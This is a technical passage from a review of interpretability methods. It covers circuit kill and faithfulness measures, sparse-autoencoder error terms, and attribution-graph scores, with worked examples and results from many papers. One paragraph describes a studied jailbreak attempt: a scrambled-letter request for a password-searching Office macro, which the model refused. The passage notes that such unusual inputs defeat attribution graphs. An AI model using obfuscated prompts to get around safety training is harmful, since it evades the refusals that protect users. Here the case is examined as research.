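Chen and colleagues then built circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges for three tasks, using noising alone or noising and denoising together. Removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing the noising-only circuits, especially when the underlying method used gradients. They report completeness as the distance between the damaged model's output and the intact model's, so a high value is good in their paper. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Faithfulness was about the same either way, which they acknowledge makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better. A researcher who measured only faithfulness would therefore not have noticed the edges missing from the noising-only circuits.

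### The kill measure

Vaidyanathan and colleagues designed the method in their October 2026 paper, *Slaying the Hydra*, to take such interactions into account. They evaluate it with a measure called kill, the share of performance that disappears when they remove the circuit:

kill = (m(M) − m(M∖C)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Kill is 1 minus the complement score, so its ideal value is 1. In the running example, it is (4.0 − 1.2)/3.5 = 0.8. Their nodes are attention heads, and they ablate a head by patching in its values from a paired prompt. Their fully ablated model has every head patched, but its MLPs still run.

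Their method learns which sets of heads do the most damage when patched at the same time. It starts with large sets, such as 20 heads in GPT-2 small, and gradually shrinks them to rank individual heads. They tested the rankings on five tasks in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives circuit recognition scores for both measures, averaged over the 15 model-task pairs.

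| Method for ranking heads | Kill | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Learned sets, one configuration per model | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Exact effect of each head, most helpful first | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Exact effect of each head, largest first regardless of sign | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Matryoshka Attribution nearly matches the learned sets on faithfulness but falls well behind on kill. It had higher faithfulness in 8 of the 15 combinations and lower kill in 12. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Matryoshka Attribution learns by patching everything outside the circuit, which is the faithfulness test, while their own method learns by patching the circuit itself. Each method does best on the test that resembles its training, as one would expect if the two tests favor different circuits.

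The table is weaker evidence that interactions matter a great deal for kill. Measuring heads one at a time works almost as well as learning sets, as long as the ranking accounts for whether each head helps or opposes the correct answer. Learned sets have a clearer advantage in Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model, where they beat all other methods on average. Training on this model took 14–16 minutes for the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for measuring every head exactly.

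Holding other heads fixed during training, so that they could not compensate, didn't improve kill in any of the three models. This is less surprising given that backup heads can respond freely during the kill test, so finding a primary head adds little to the score if its backups can replace it.

### How much damage is enough?

A large drop in performance is hard to interpret without a comparison, since removing many components at random may also do damage. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for this and applied them to six published circuits made of attention heads, MLPs and the edges between them. Two were synthetic circuits built into a model by design, and four came from trained transformers.

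Their strictest test of removal is for statistical independence between the complement's performance and the intact model's. If the circuit contains all the information relevant to the task, knowing how well the model does on an example should not help predict how well the complement does. Both synthetic circuits passed, as did the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The circuits for identifying indirect objects, choosing a later year and completing Python documentation all failed.

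Passing the independence test is limited evidence, because the test may have missed a dependence, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often that happens. A complement could also pass with a high score if it scored the same on every example, because a constant is independent of everything.

A more lenient test compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing random circuits of the same size. For all four circuits from trained models, removing the circuit did significantly more damage than removing random circuits drawn from its complement. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, the difference was no longer significant for the Python circuit.

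For two tasks, identifying indirect objects and predicting later years, removing the circuit changed the model's performance more than removing the entire model did. This can happen when a circuit contains only nodes that favor the correct answer, because removing it leaves the opposing nodes in place. In the running example, those nodes alone have a faithfulness of −0.43, so kill would be 1.43. Shi and colleagues saw the effect when they patched in values from another input but not when they used zero ablation. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough on its own to judge the circuit.

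### Removing features

The studies of backups, gates and kill all concern attention heads and other large components. For circuits made of learned features, the main evidence comes from Marks and colleagues, who tested Pythia-70M on agreement tasks. Ablating only a few nodes of a feature circuit eliminated the model's performance, while the same effect took hundreds of nodes when the nodes were neurons.

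Removing a few nodes is enough to disrupt the behavior, even though a feature circuit needs roughly 100 nodes to account for most of the performance. These results are compatible if the features work as in the AND model. Breaking one step of the agreement algorithm, such as carrying the subject's number to the verb, stops the process, so the circuit can work on its own only if it includes every step.

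The choice of nodes probably contributes to this. Marks and colleagues use features of the residual stream at every layer, and anything an early layer computes has to pass through the residual stream to affect the output. If a few features carry the subject's number at some layer, ablating them blocks information from many earlier nodes. The result is therefore good evidence that the agreement behavior depends on those features, but much weaker evidence that they explain it, because a single bottleneck can bring the complement score to 0 even if the circuit leaves out every other step.

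The result also provides some evidence about redundancy. Marks and colleagues choose nodes by estimating their effects one at a time, which tends to miss backups and OR gates. If the model had strong backups for the chosen features, much of the performance should have survived the ablation. It did not, even with all the error terms left in place.

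## How much of a feature circuit's performance depends on its error terms?

When Marks and colleagues ablated a few features and left every error term in place, the model could no longer choose the right verb, so the error terms could not do the task by themselves. The model also did badly when they kept the features and removed the error terms. These results are compatible because the first experiment left the error terms in place, so it did not test whether the model needs them.

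### Four ways to treat error terms

| Treatment | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Keep an error node if its effect exceeds the threshold | How well do the most important nodes do the task, readable or not? |
| Ablate all error nodes | How well do the features do the task alone? |
| Ablate only the error nodes of attention and MLP sublayers | Does it matter where the dictionary fails? |
| Keep all error terms and ablate features | How well do the errors do the task without those features? |

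By default, Marks and colleagues select error nodes by the same threshold as features, so their main faithfulness scores measure features and errors together.

Removing an error node means setting it to its average over the task's sentences. Later layers then receive x̂ plus the average error instead of x̂ + ε. This preserves what the error has in common across sentences but removes any differences between singular and plural subjects.

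When researchers ablate features but keep the errors, each error has to stay at its original value. ε is defined as whatever the features leave over, so recalculating it would undo the ablation. In the earlier example, x = (2.0, 1.1, 0.3), two features give the reconstruction (1.9, 1.0, 0), and the error is (0.1, 0.1, 0.3). Ablating the first feature changes the reconstruction to (0, 1.0, 0). Recalculating the error as x − x̂ would then give (2.0, 0.1, 0.3), and the sum would still be x. With the original error, later layers receive (0.1, 1.1, 0.3). The same problem affects the gradients that estimate each node's effect. Marks and colleagues treat the error as a constant when they compute a feature's gradient, since every feature's gradient would otherwise be zero.

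Researchers can also choose whether to let error terms in later layers respond to the damaged input or hold them at their values from an undamaged run. Those values may contain information that the model computed with the help of the ablated features. Holding the errors fixed therefore gives them the best chance of doing the task, so if the model still fails, that is stronger evidence that the errors are not enough.

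### One error node is not one feature

Counting an error node as one node, like a feature, makes a circuit look smaller than it is. A feature contributes a fixed direction scaled by one number, while an error node is a vector that can point in any direction and has 512 components in Pythia-70M and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B.

A low node count doesn't show that a circuit is interpretable. Suppose the dictionaries for Pythia-70M always returned zero, so that the error terms contained the full activations. Each of the four layers in the faithfulness test has three error nodes per token: one for the attention output, one for the MLP output and one for the residual stream. If "The athlete that the managers like" is six tokens long, it has 4 × 3 × 6 = 72 error nodes. A circuit made of those 72 uninterpretable nodes would have a faithfulness of 1 and would be smaller than the real feature circuits.

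This is why Marks and colleagues also plotted faithfulness without error nodes. In the 2024 version of their paper, they add informally that error nodes accounted for a smaller proportion of the total effect when the SAEs were better, which favors the default treatment. They suggest that this proportion could measure SAE quality.

### Results with error nodes removed

Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual stream's error nodes limited the faithfulness of circuits in both Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and adding more features did not remove this limit. Removing only the attention and MLP error nodes did less harm.

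The model's structure makes this difference likely. An attention or MLP error is the part of one sublayer's contribution that the dictionary missed, and the rest of the residual stream still reaches later layers without it. A residual-stream error is the part the dictionary missed from everything the model has computed so far for that token. Every later layer reads from the residual stream, so information that is only in the error can't reach those layers if the error is removed.

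Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, found the same pattern using a different estimate of each node's effect. They replaced the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backward through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. For circuits without attention and MLP error terms, this method gave somewhat higher faithfulness than integrated gradients. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from how Marks and colleagues ranked the nodes. It could still come from the SAEs, because both studies used the same ones for Pythia-70M and shared three of Marks and colleagues' four tasks.

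In a later post, *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues measured how much ablating error nodes reduces faithfulness, using Gemma-2-2B and ready-made SAEs on agreement across a relative clause. Faithfulness fell to 0.13 when they ablated the residual stream's error nodes at the last token in every layer except the final two.

The damage was spread over many layers. Before layer 10, ablating the errors of a few adjacent layers left faithfulness between 0.8 and 1. Ablating the errors of eight adjacent layers at once did the most harm in layers 11–18, reducing faithfulness to about 0.3. Testing error nodes one layer at a time would have greatly understated their combined importance.

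These scores apply only to sentences on which the model strongly prefers the correct verb. Kutsyk and colleagues calculate faithfulness for each sentence and then average the results, whereas Marks and colleagues average the metric before they divide. Dividing for each sentence produces extreme values when the intact model scores about the same as the fully ablated one. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.83 on all 50,538 sentences, but 0.53 on the 16,433 for which the model's score was above 4. It worked well on about half of those 16,433 sentences and failed almost completely on the rest.

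### Why there is no single share

As an illustration, suppose a model has a faithfulness of 0.13 without its error terms and 0 without its features. These numbers come from separate experiments by Kutsyk and colleagues and by Marks and colleagues, which ablated different nodes, so they don't describe a single circuit.

| | Errors kept | Errors ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Features kept | 1 | 0.13 |
| Features ablated | 0 | 0 |

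Removing only the errors from the intact model lowers performance by 0.87, and removing only the features lowers it by 1. These losses add up to 1.87, more than the full performance of 1. Restoring only the errors to the fully ablated model does not improve performance, and restoring only the features raises it by 0.13. The errors therefore account for 87% of performance if they are restored last and 0% if they are restored first.

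This is close to the AND case among the earlier toy models, in which each path is useless without the other. Averaging over the two orders, as the Shapley value from game theory does, gives 43.5% to the errors and 56.5% to the features. Those shares add up to 100% only because the method splits the joint contribution of 0.87 equally, and nothing in the model determines that split.

A paper should report two numbers, one from removing the features and one from removing the error terms. The first number alone can make the circuit look nearly complete, while the second alone can make the features look nearly useless.

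### Why a small error can matter

An error's size is a poor guide to its importance, as the earlier example with three coordinates showed, because a task can depend on a very small part of the variance. Suppose the difference between singular and plural subjects accounts for 1% of an activation vector's variance over ordinary text. An SAE could explain 95% of the variance and still miss that difference completely, leaving all the information relevant to the agreement task in the error term.

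The direction of an error matters as well as its size. Gurnee (2024) found that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions raises a model's prediction loss more than random changes of the same size do, which suggested that SAE errors are unusually harmful. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that this effect disappeared in two follow-up studies the same year, which replaced the random direction with the direction of the difference between two randomly chosen activations.

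A likely explanation is that activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A random change is mostly in directions where activations hardly vary, and the model may be insensitive to changes there. The difference between two real activations is in directions where activations do vary. SAE errors seem to be about as harmful as realistic changes of the same size, so Gurnee's result is no longer good evidence that the errors are pathological.

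### The part of the error that persists

If errors consisted only of features that the dictionary had not yet learned, a large enough dictionary would eliminate them. Engels and colleagues tested how far this is true by trying to predict the error from the activation. For each of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they collected about 247,000 activations, fitted a linear map from x to ε(x) on 150,000 of them, and measured its accuracy on the rest.

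The linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE. The error's squared length was even easier to predict, with a linear function of the activation explaining 70–95% of its variance in most cases and less in the first and last few layers. Errors are therefore far from random noise. Large SAEs also tended to have high error on the same tokens as small ones.

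Engels and colleagues call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. They measure the nonlinear part as a share of the variance of the original activation:

nonlinear share = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx)

Here B is the fitted linear map and R² is the share of the variance of x that the sum x̂ + Bx explains. If an SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained and the map predicts half of that error, the nonlinear share is 10%. If a wider SAE leaves 15% unexplained but the nonlinear share is still 10%, the map predicts only a third of the error.

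This is roughly what they found in the middle layers of the two Gemma models. With the number of active features held constant, wider SAEs had smaller errors, but the nonlinear part of the error hardly changed. If the trend continues, wider dictionaries will reduce the errors only to a floor.

SAEs trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed their target less well and had less interpretable features than SAEs trained on the linear error. This suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer ordinary features that a bigger dictionary could learn. Some of the nonlinear part may come from the SAE itself but, like the linear part, it raised the model's prediction loss in proportion to its size.

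Engels and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the nonlinear error. Choosing the active features by a more careful search on each input, instead of using the SAE's encoder, reduced it only slightly. Predicting part of it from the SAE outputs of earlier components reduced it more. Some error that looks unavoidable at one point in the model can therefore be recovered from the features of earlier components.

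Their measurements use ordinary text and average over all kinds of predictions, so they don't show whether the errors that matter in the agreement circuit are linear or nonlinear.

### What the errors do in the agreement circuit

Kutsyk and colleagues investigated what those errors contribute. In the circuit diagrams of Marks and colleagues, they noticed a long series of error nodes at the last token leading to a plural-subject feature in layer 18. They guessed that the model computes this feature gradually over many layers, and that the SAEs capture the finished feature but miss the intermediate steps.

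If the errors mattered only because computing the feature requires them, then ablating the errors and setting the feature back to its clean value would recover all the lost performance.

Restoring one feature was not enough, but restoring about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness from 0.13 to between 0.75 and 0.9, depending on the experiment variant. This recovered roughly 70–90% of the lost faithfulness. When Kutsyk and colleagues set the error terms to zero instead of to their mean, restoring 100 features brought faithfulness to 1.0.

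The experiment supports the idea that errors help to compute readable features, and it explains how both kinds of node can be necessary. Removing an error in layer 12 also damages the layer 18 features that the model computes from it. Removing those features leaves later layers without the result of that computation, even though the layer 12 errors are intact.

But it doesn't prove that the errors work only this way. The clean values come from a run in which the errors were present, so they already contain the subject's number. Restoring them might therefore rescue the behavior even if the errors normally affect the output by another route. Kutsyk and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also consider whether the errors may contain ordinary features that the SAEs failed to learn, or older versions of the same mechanism that the model still uses.

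A reader of the post suggested a simpler explanation, that later layers may fail without the error term just because their inputs are then unlike any in training. The reader proposed restoring the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately. If only the nonlinear part mattered, the error term might just be keeping those inputs similar to the ones in training.

Kutsyk replied that patching in error terms from a sentence with the opposite grammatical number makes the model favor the other verb. An error term that merely kept the input normal should not do this, so the errors must carry information about the particular sentence. The reader agreed that this greatly weakened the simpler explanation, although both effects could be present.

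The reader also suggested why an SAE might leave such information out. If an intermediate step takes up several dimensions but has a small magnitude, representing it would require several features and barely improve the reconstruction. Dictionary training would favor other features, even if the step was very useful to the model.

A separate experiment by Hua shows that it is easy to overestimate what error terms contain. Hua trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect facts about a sentence, such as whether it was true. At first, probes on the error term were more accurate than probes on the full activation, which seemed to suggest that SAEs leave out some especially useful information. With a better training method, probes on the full activation were the most accurate.

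Kutsyk and colleagues planned to look for the intermediate steps with crosscoders, which are dictionaries that represent several layers at once. Many of the features never became active and the training did not work well enough, so the hypothesis about gradual computation has not been tested in the most direct way.

### Leaving the errors out of the evaluation

Some newer work avoids the problem by scoring circuits without error terms. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which finds connections between features by sparse linear regression. It predicts each feature from the features in an earlier layer, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. The method needs only activations from ordinary runs, not ablations or gradients through the model.

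Yin and colleagues applied CircuitLasso to GPT-2 small and a dataset of sentences that linguists had labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. They compared their circuits with those from the method of Marks and colleagues, which they call SHIFT. For a fair comparison, they excluded SAE errors and the SAEs for attention and MLP outputs from SHIFT. They report that CircuitLasso's scores in the keeping and removing tests are comparable to SHIFT's.

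This comparison shows how the methods perform when both use the same restricted set of nodes. It can't show how much of GPT-2's behavior depends on the errors, because no version includes them. Yin and colleagues also tested removing individual edges, but they did so inside their regression model, which has no nodes for SAE errors. They list reconstruction error as a limitation because it means the circuit's features are not the only causes of later features.

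The behavior is also a weak test. Yin and colleagues measured the scores on the same sentences they used to fit the regression. Their best classifier was right on 95.7% of those sentences but only 72.8% of new ones. Even with a penalty that left almost nothing of the regression, accuracy on new sentences was 69.1%. High faithfulness on the training sentences may therefore reflect the fit to those sentences more than how GPT-2 represents grammar.

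A second application gives better evidence that features can be useful without errors. The task is to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, after training on data in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. Yin and colleagues took the SAE features from one layer, set those related to gender to zero, and passed the rest directly to a classifier. The error term never reached the classifier. On balanced data, after retraining the classifier, they obtained these accuracies:

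| Model | CircuitLasso | SHIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 94.2% | 93.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.9% | 96.0% |

The features at that layer evidently contain enough information to identify the profession. But the language model computed their values in an ordinary run, with the earlier layers intact. As with the restored features in the agreement circuit, good performance with these values does not show that the model could have computed them without the activity that the dictionaries miss.

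## How much influence do error nodes carry in attribution graphs?

An attribution graph gives a single figure for the error terms' share of the model's behavior, which ablation doesn't, because features and errors depend on each other. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues rewrite the model so that each node's input is a sum of separate contributions, which can be expressed as percentages. These percentages require no ablation, but they depend on a convention for combining contributions along paths.

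### From edges to influence

The graph contains token embeddings, active features, output logits, and one error node for each layer and token. The weight of an edge between two features is the source feature's activation times a fixed weight. This fixed weight sums over every path from the source's decoder vectors to the receiving feature's encoder vector, either directly through the residual stream or through attention heads. When the source is a token embedding or error node, its whole vector replaces the activation and decoder vectors. The contributions to a feature add up to its pre-activation, which determines whether the feature is active and how strongly.

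The model computes each error from the prompt, but error nodes have no incoming edges, so an attribution graph doesn't show where their influence came from. In such a graph, the error terms that carry the subject's number in the agreement circuit would feed the plural-subject features without any visible connection to the subject.

To measure influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide it by the sum of the absolute values entering the same node. If a feature receives +4 from a token and −1 from an error node, the sum is 5, so the token's share is 0.8 and the error node's is 0.2. The matrix A contains these shares, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each source.

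The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If the output gets 0.5 of its input from a feature, and the feature gets 0.4 of its input from a token, then the path from the token to the output has strength 0.2. The entries of A are the strengths of paths with one edge, those of A² add up all paths with two edges, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

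where I is the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms because the graph has no loops. The inverse gives the same result in one step, since multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A leaves only I.

A graph can have several output nodes, one for each likely next token. Ameisen and colleagues average the influence over these nodes, weighting each by its token's probability.

### A worked graph

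Suppose a graph has one token, two features and one output, and each row of this table gives the shares of a node's input:

| Receiving node | From the token | From F1 | From F2 | From error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.8 | – | – | 0.2 |
| F2 | 0 | 0.7 | – | 0.3 |
| Output | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The influence on the output, sorted by the number of edges in the path, is then:

| Source | One edge | Two edges | Three edges | Total |
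|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| F1 | 0.3 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Token | 0 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336 | 0.576 |
| Error nodes | 0.1 | 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.084 | 0.424 |

The totals for the token and the error nodes add up to 1, because every path traced backward from the output ends at either the token or an error node. The sum leaves out the totals for F1 and F2 because features lie in the middle of paths.

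Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write out formulas for the two scores that Ameisen and colleagues introduced. The graph replacement score is the total influence of the token embeddings on the output:

replacement = Σ B(output, e), summed over all tokens e

In the example it is 0.576, so 57.6% of the influence on the output traces back through features to the prompt, and the other 42.4% starts at error nodes.

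The graph completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs. If f(v) is the share of node v's input that comes from tokens and features, then

completeness = Σ B(output, v) f(v) / Σ B(output, v)

Both sums run over the features and the output, and the output itself has weight 1.

| Node v | Weight | f(v) | Weight × f(v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| F1 | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.576 |
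| F2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Total | 2.32 | | 1.896 |

The completeness score is 1.896/2.32 ≈ 0.82. The same graph therefore looks 82% explained by one score and 58% by the other.

### How error compounds along a path

The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because a path counts as explained only if no error enters at any step. In a chain where every node gets 90% of its input from the previous node and 10% from an error node, completeness is 0.9 at any length, but the replacement score falls from 0.9 with one edge to 0.81 with two, 0.66 with four and 0.43 with eight.

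There is an exact relation between the scores. Imagine tracing backward from the output and choosing one input at each node, with a probability equal to its share, until the path reaches a token or an error node. The replacement score is the probability that the path ends at a token. The sum of the weights, 2.32 in the example, is the average number of edges in such a path. Each edge has on average an 18.3% chance of leading to an error node, which is 1 minus the completeness score. It follows that

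1 − replacement = (average path length) × (1 − completeness)

In the example, 0.424 = 2.32 × 0.183. Anyone who knows both scores for a graph can calculate its average path length and tell whether a low replacement score comes from large errors at each step or from many steps.

### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues give these scores for two sets of transcoders, each with 10 million features, trained on their 18-layer model:

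| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The scores describe a single prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model continues with "telephone". The graphs shown with the scores are pruned. The paper separately plots averages over 260 short passages of ordinary text, as curves for dictionaries of different sizes. For both the single prompt and the averages, changing from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders brought the biggest improvement of any change in method.

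On the telephone prompt, the per-layer transcoders have a lower replacement score than the CLT (0.37 versus 0.61), mostly because their paths are longer. The relation between the two scores gives an average path length of 0.63/0.22 ≈ 2.9 edges for the per-layer transcoders and 0.39/0.20 ≈ 2.0 edges for the CLT. The share of error at each step is almost the same, at 0.22 and 0.20. If the per-layer graph had kept its completeness of 0.78 but had paths as short as the CLT's, its replacement score would have been about 0.57.

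Per-layer graphs have longer paths partly because models amplify the same information repeatedly. The residual stream tends to grow through the layers, so a model has to keep amplifying information to preserve it. Per-layer transcoders represent each amplification as a new feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, whereas the CLT needed only features in layer 1. With 10% error at each step, seven edges reduce a replacement score to 0.48.

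Merging such a chain makes the graph easier to read, but it can also raise the score by leaving out part of the model's computation. In the per-layer graph for this prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. If it happens in the model, the shorter path scores higher because it omits those steps.

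### Larger dictionaries

Adding features also raised both scores, with what Ameisen and colleagues describe as large but diminishing returns. Their biggest dictionaries still left a considerable error:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalized reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

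Claude 3.5 Haiku is a commercial model from Anthropic. Its dictionary has three times as many features as the one for the small research model, and more of them are active at once, but the error is nearly twice as large.

Zhuo and colleagues measured how much CLTs improve with more features on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters and 36 layers. Doubling the number of features in the dictionary lowered the unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features lowered it by about 9%. If the first rate held, halving the unexplained variance would take a dictionary about 75 times as large, but this estimate is a long extrapolation from dictionaries that differed in size by only a factor of four.

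An error of 11.5% has a large effect when nothing corrects it. With this dictionary and no error terms, the 18-layer model's most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. This test is stricter than either graph score because a mistake in an early layer changes the input to every later one. The graph scores include the error terms, so every activation is correct, and they measure only where the influence starts.

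### A prompt that is almost all error

Averages over ordinary text are a poor guide to unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues describe an attempted jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training, that asks for an Office macro to search for passwords. The request is written with scrambled letters and erratic capitals. The model refuses, and its graph contains features related to refusal where the answer begins. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't be used to trace which parts of the request activated the refusal features.

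Ameisen and colleagues think the cause is how unusual the prompt is, since a dictionary trained on typical text is likely to reconstruct unusual text badly. This seriously limits the use of attribution graphs to investigate attacks, because attackers often choose unusual inputs on purpose. The average scores also exclude every case in which the model predicted the wrong token, so they are a poor guide to how well the method explains mistakes.

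A graph can score high on completeness despite this kind of failure. Suppose the output gets all its input from a refusal feature, the refusal feature from a second feature, the second from a third, and the third from an error node. Three of the four non-error nodes have fully explained inputs, so completeness is 0.75. The replacement score is 0, because no path connects the prompt to the output. A reader of this graph could follow the last few steps of the refusal without learning what triggered it.

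### Scores on open-weight models

Other groups have since applied the method to models with public weights. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a software library that builds the graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. They warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its flow starts at error nodes. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from several companies and research organizations, concludes that in many cases error nodes are too common to trace the important circuits.

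Published scores vary a good deal. Zhuo and colleagues compared four CLTs on 100 prompts whose next token had to be rare, absent from the prompt and not too easy to predict. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports approximate figures for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a LessWrong post, gives averages for two prompts about capital cities.

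| Source | Model | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.58–0.62 | 0.89–0.90 |
| *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* | Gemma-2-2B, selected subgraphs | 0.53 | 0.83 |

In every row, error nodes supply a small share of the typical node's input but a much larger share of the influence on the output. For Qwen3-8B-Base, about 10% of the input to important nodes comes from errors, while about 40% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. The relation between the scores implies that paths in this model's graphs have roughly four edges on average.

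The table isn't enough to conclude that larger models have lower scores, because the prompts differ in difficulty and the dictionaries differ in size and in the number of active features. GPT-2's replacement score of 0.77, for example, is for a simple prompt from Draye and colleagues, 'The opposite of "large" is'. The Gemma scores are not comparable with scores for whole graphs because they describe subgraphs, which leave out part of the original graph.

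Lindsey and colleagues compared kinds of transcoders using 260 prompts for GPT-2. CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders with about the same number of parameters, as they did for Llama 3.2 1B. However, they judged the per-layer transcoders not dramatically worse. The gap between 0.61 and 0.37 on the telephone prompt may therefore exaggerate how much the choice of transcoder usually matters.

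### Why better reconstruction doesn't always raise the score

Lindsey and colleagues found that reconstruction error and replacement score are closely related within one type of transcoder, but that the relation differs between types. The dictionary with the smallest reconstruction error therefore does not necessarily have the highest replacement score.

Skip transcoders add a direct linear connection from the MLP's input to the reconstructed output, alongside the features. This lowers the reconstruction error, but for GPT-2 it generally didn't raise the replacement score, probably because the connection passes on everything in the residual stream, including the errors of earlier layers. All of this improves the reconstruction, but only the part that comes from tokens and earlier features counts toward the replacement score.

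Lindsey and colleagues also tried to remove the errors through training. They ran GPT-2 with all of its transcoders substituted in at once and no error nodes, and fine-tuned the transcoders to match the original model's predictions. This made the transcoders better at running without error terms. The difference from the original predictions, measured as KL divergence, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705, meaning that a slightly larger share of the influence in the ordinary graph now started at error nodes. Draye and colleagues tried optimizing the replacement score directly and found the results unstable and noisy.

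The four CLTs of Zhuo and colleagues differ in how they choose which features are active:

| Method | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU: each feature has its own threshold | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK: the strongest 10 in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK: thresholds estimated after training | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
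| Cross-Layer TopK: the strongest 360 across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

JumpReLU has the worst reconstruction but the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues explain this by its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths. Cross-Layer TopK, their own method, has only slightly less unexplained variance than Per-Layer TopK, but its replacement score is 0.04 higher. Cross-Layer TopK shifts active features from the last layers to the middle ones, where reconstruction is hardest. In layers 15–19, Per-Layer TopK leaves more than 40% of the variance unexplained. Errors there may matter more than the average suggests if many paths pass through those layers, but they did not test this.

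Average error is also a poor guide for conversations. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) evaluates both scores on 300 conversations of two to six turns. Features trained to describe a whole turn did better than single-token features that the researchers combined afterward, even though the model that learned the whole-turn features had a slightly higher error when reconstructing single tokens (0.167 compared with 0.162).

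### When a paper lists no error nodes

A graph without error nodes would trivially get perfect scores. If someone deleted the error nodes from the worked graph and normalized again, F1 would get all its input from the token and F2 all its input from F1. The output would get two thirds of its input from F2 and one third from F1. Both scores would be 1, although the dictionary would be no better.

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs for Gemma-3-4B, an open model that accepts images as well as text. These graphs most likely include error nodes, although the paper's definition of the graph lists only token embeddings, active features and output logits. Earlier in the paper, they say they keep each transcoder's reconstruction error as a separate error node, and they built the graphs with an extended version of the circuit-tracer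 library, which includes such nodes. They also state that the contributions to each node explain its input completely, which is true only if the graph includes the errors.

The main text gives neither score, so readers can't tell how much of the influence starts at error nodes. There is some reason to expect a low replacement score. Yang and colleagues used per-layer transcoders and often saw many near-duplicate visual features in a graph. If these features form chains like the one for Copenhagen, error can enter at every link.

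*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph that uses all the MLP neurons as nodes has a replacement score of 1.0. Such a graph has no error left for error nodes to contain, so it gets this score whether or not anyone can interpret the neurons.

### What absolute values hide

Taking absolute values keeps every share between 0 and 1, but it adds opposing contributions together instead of letting them cancel. The resulting share for error nodes can be too high or too low.

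The error nodes' share of influence is too high when it is computed from absolute values and the errors cancel. Suppose a node receives +10 from features, +5 from the error node in one layer and −5 from the error node in the next. The errors add up to zero, so the features account for the node's entire net input of 10. But the absolute values add up to 20, 10 of which come from the errors, so the errors' share is 50%.

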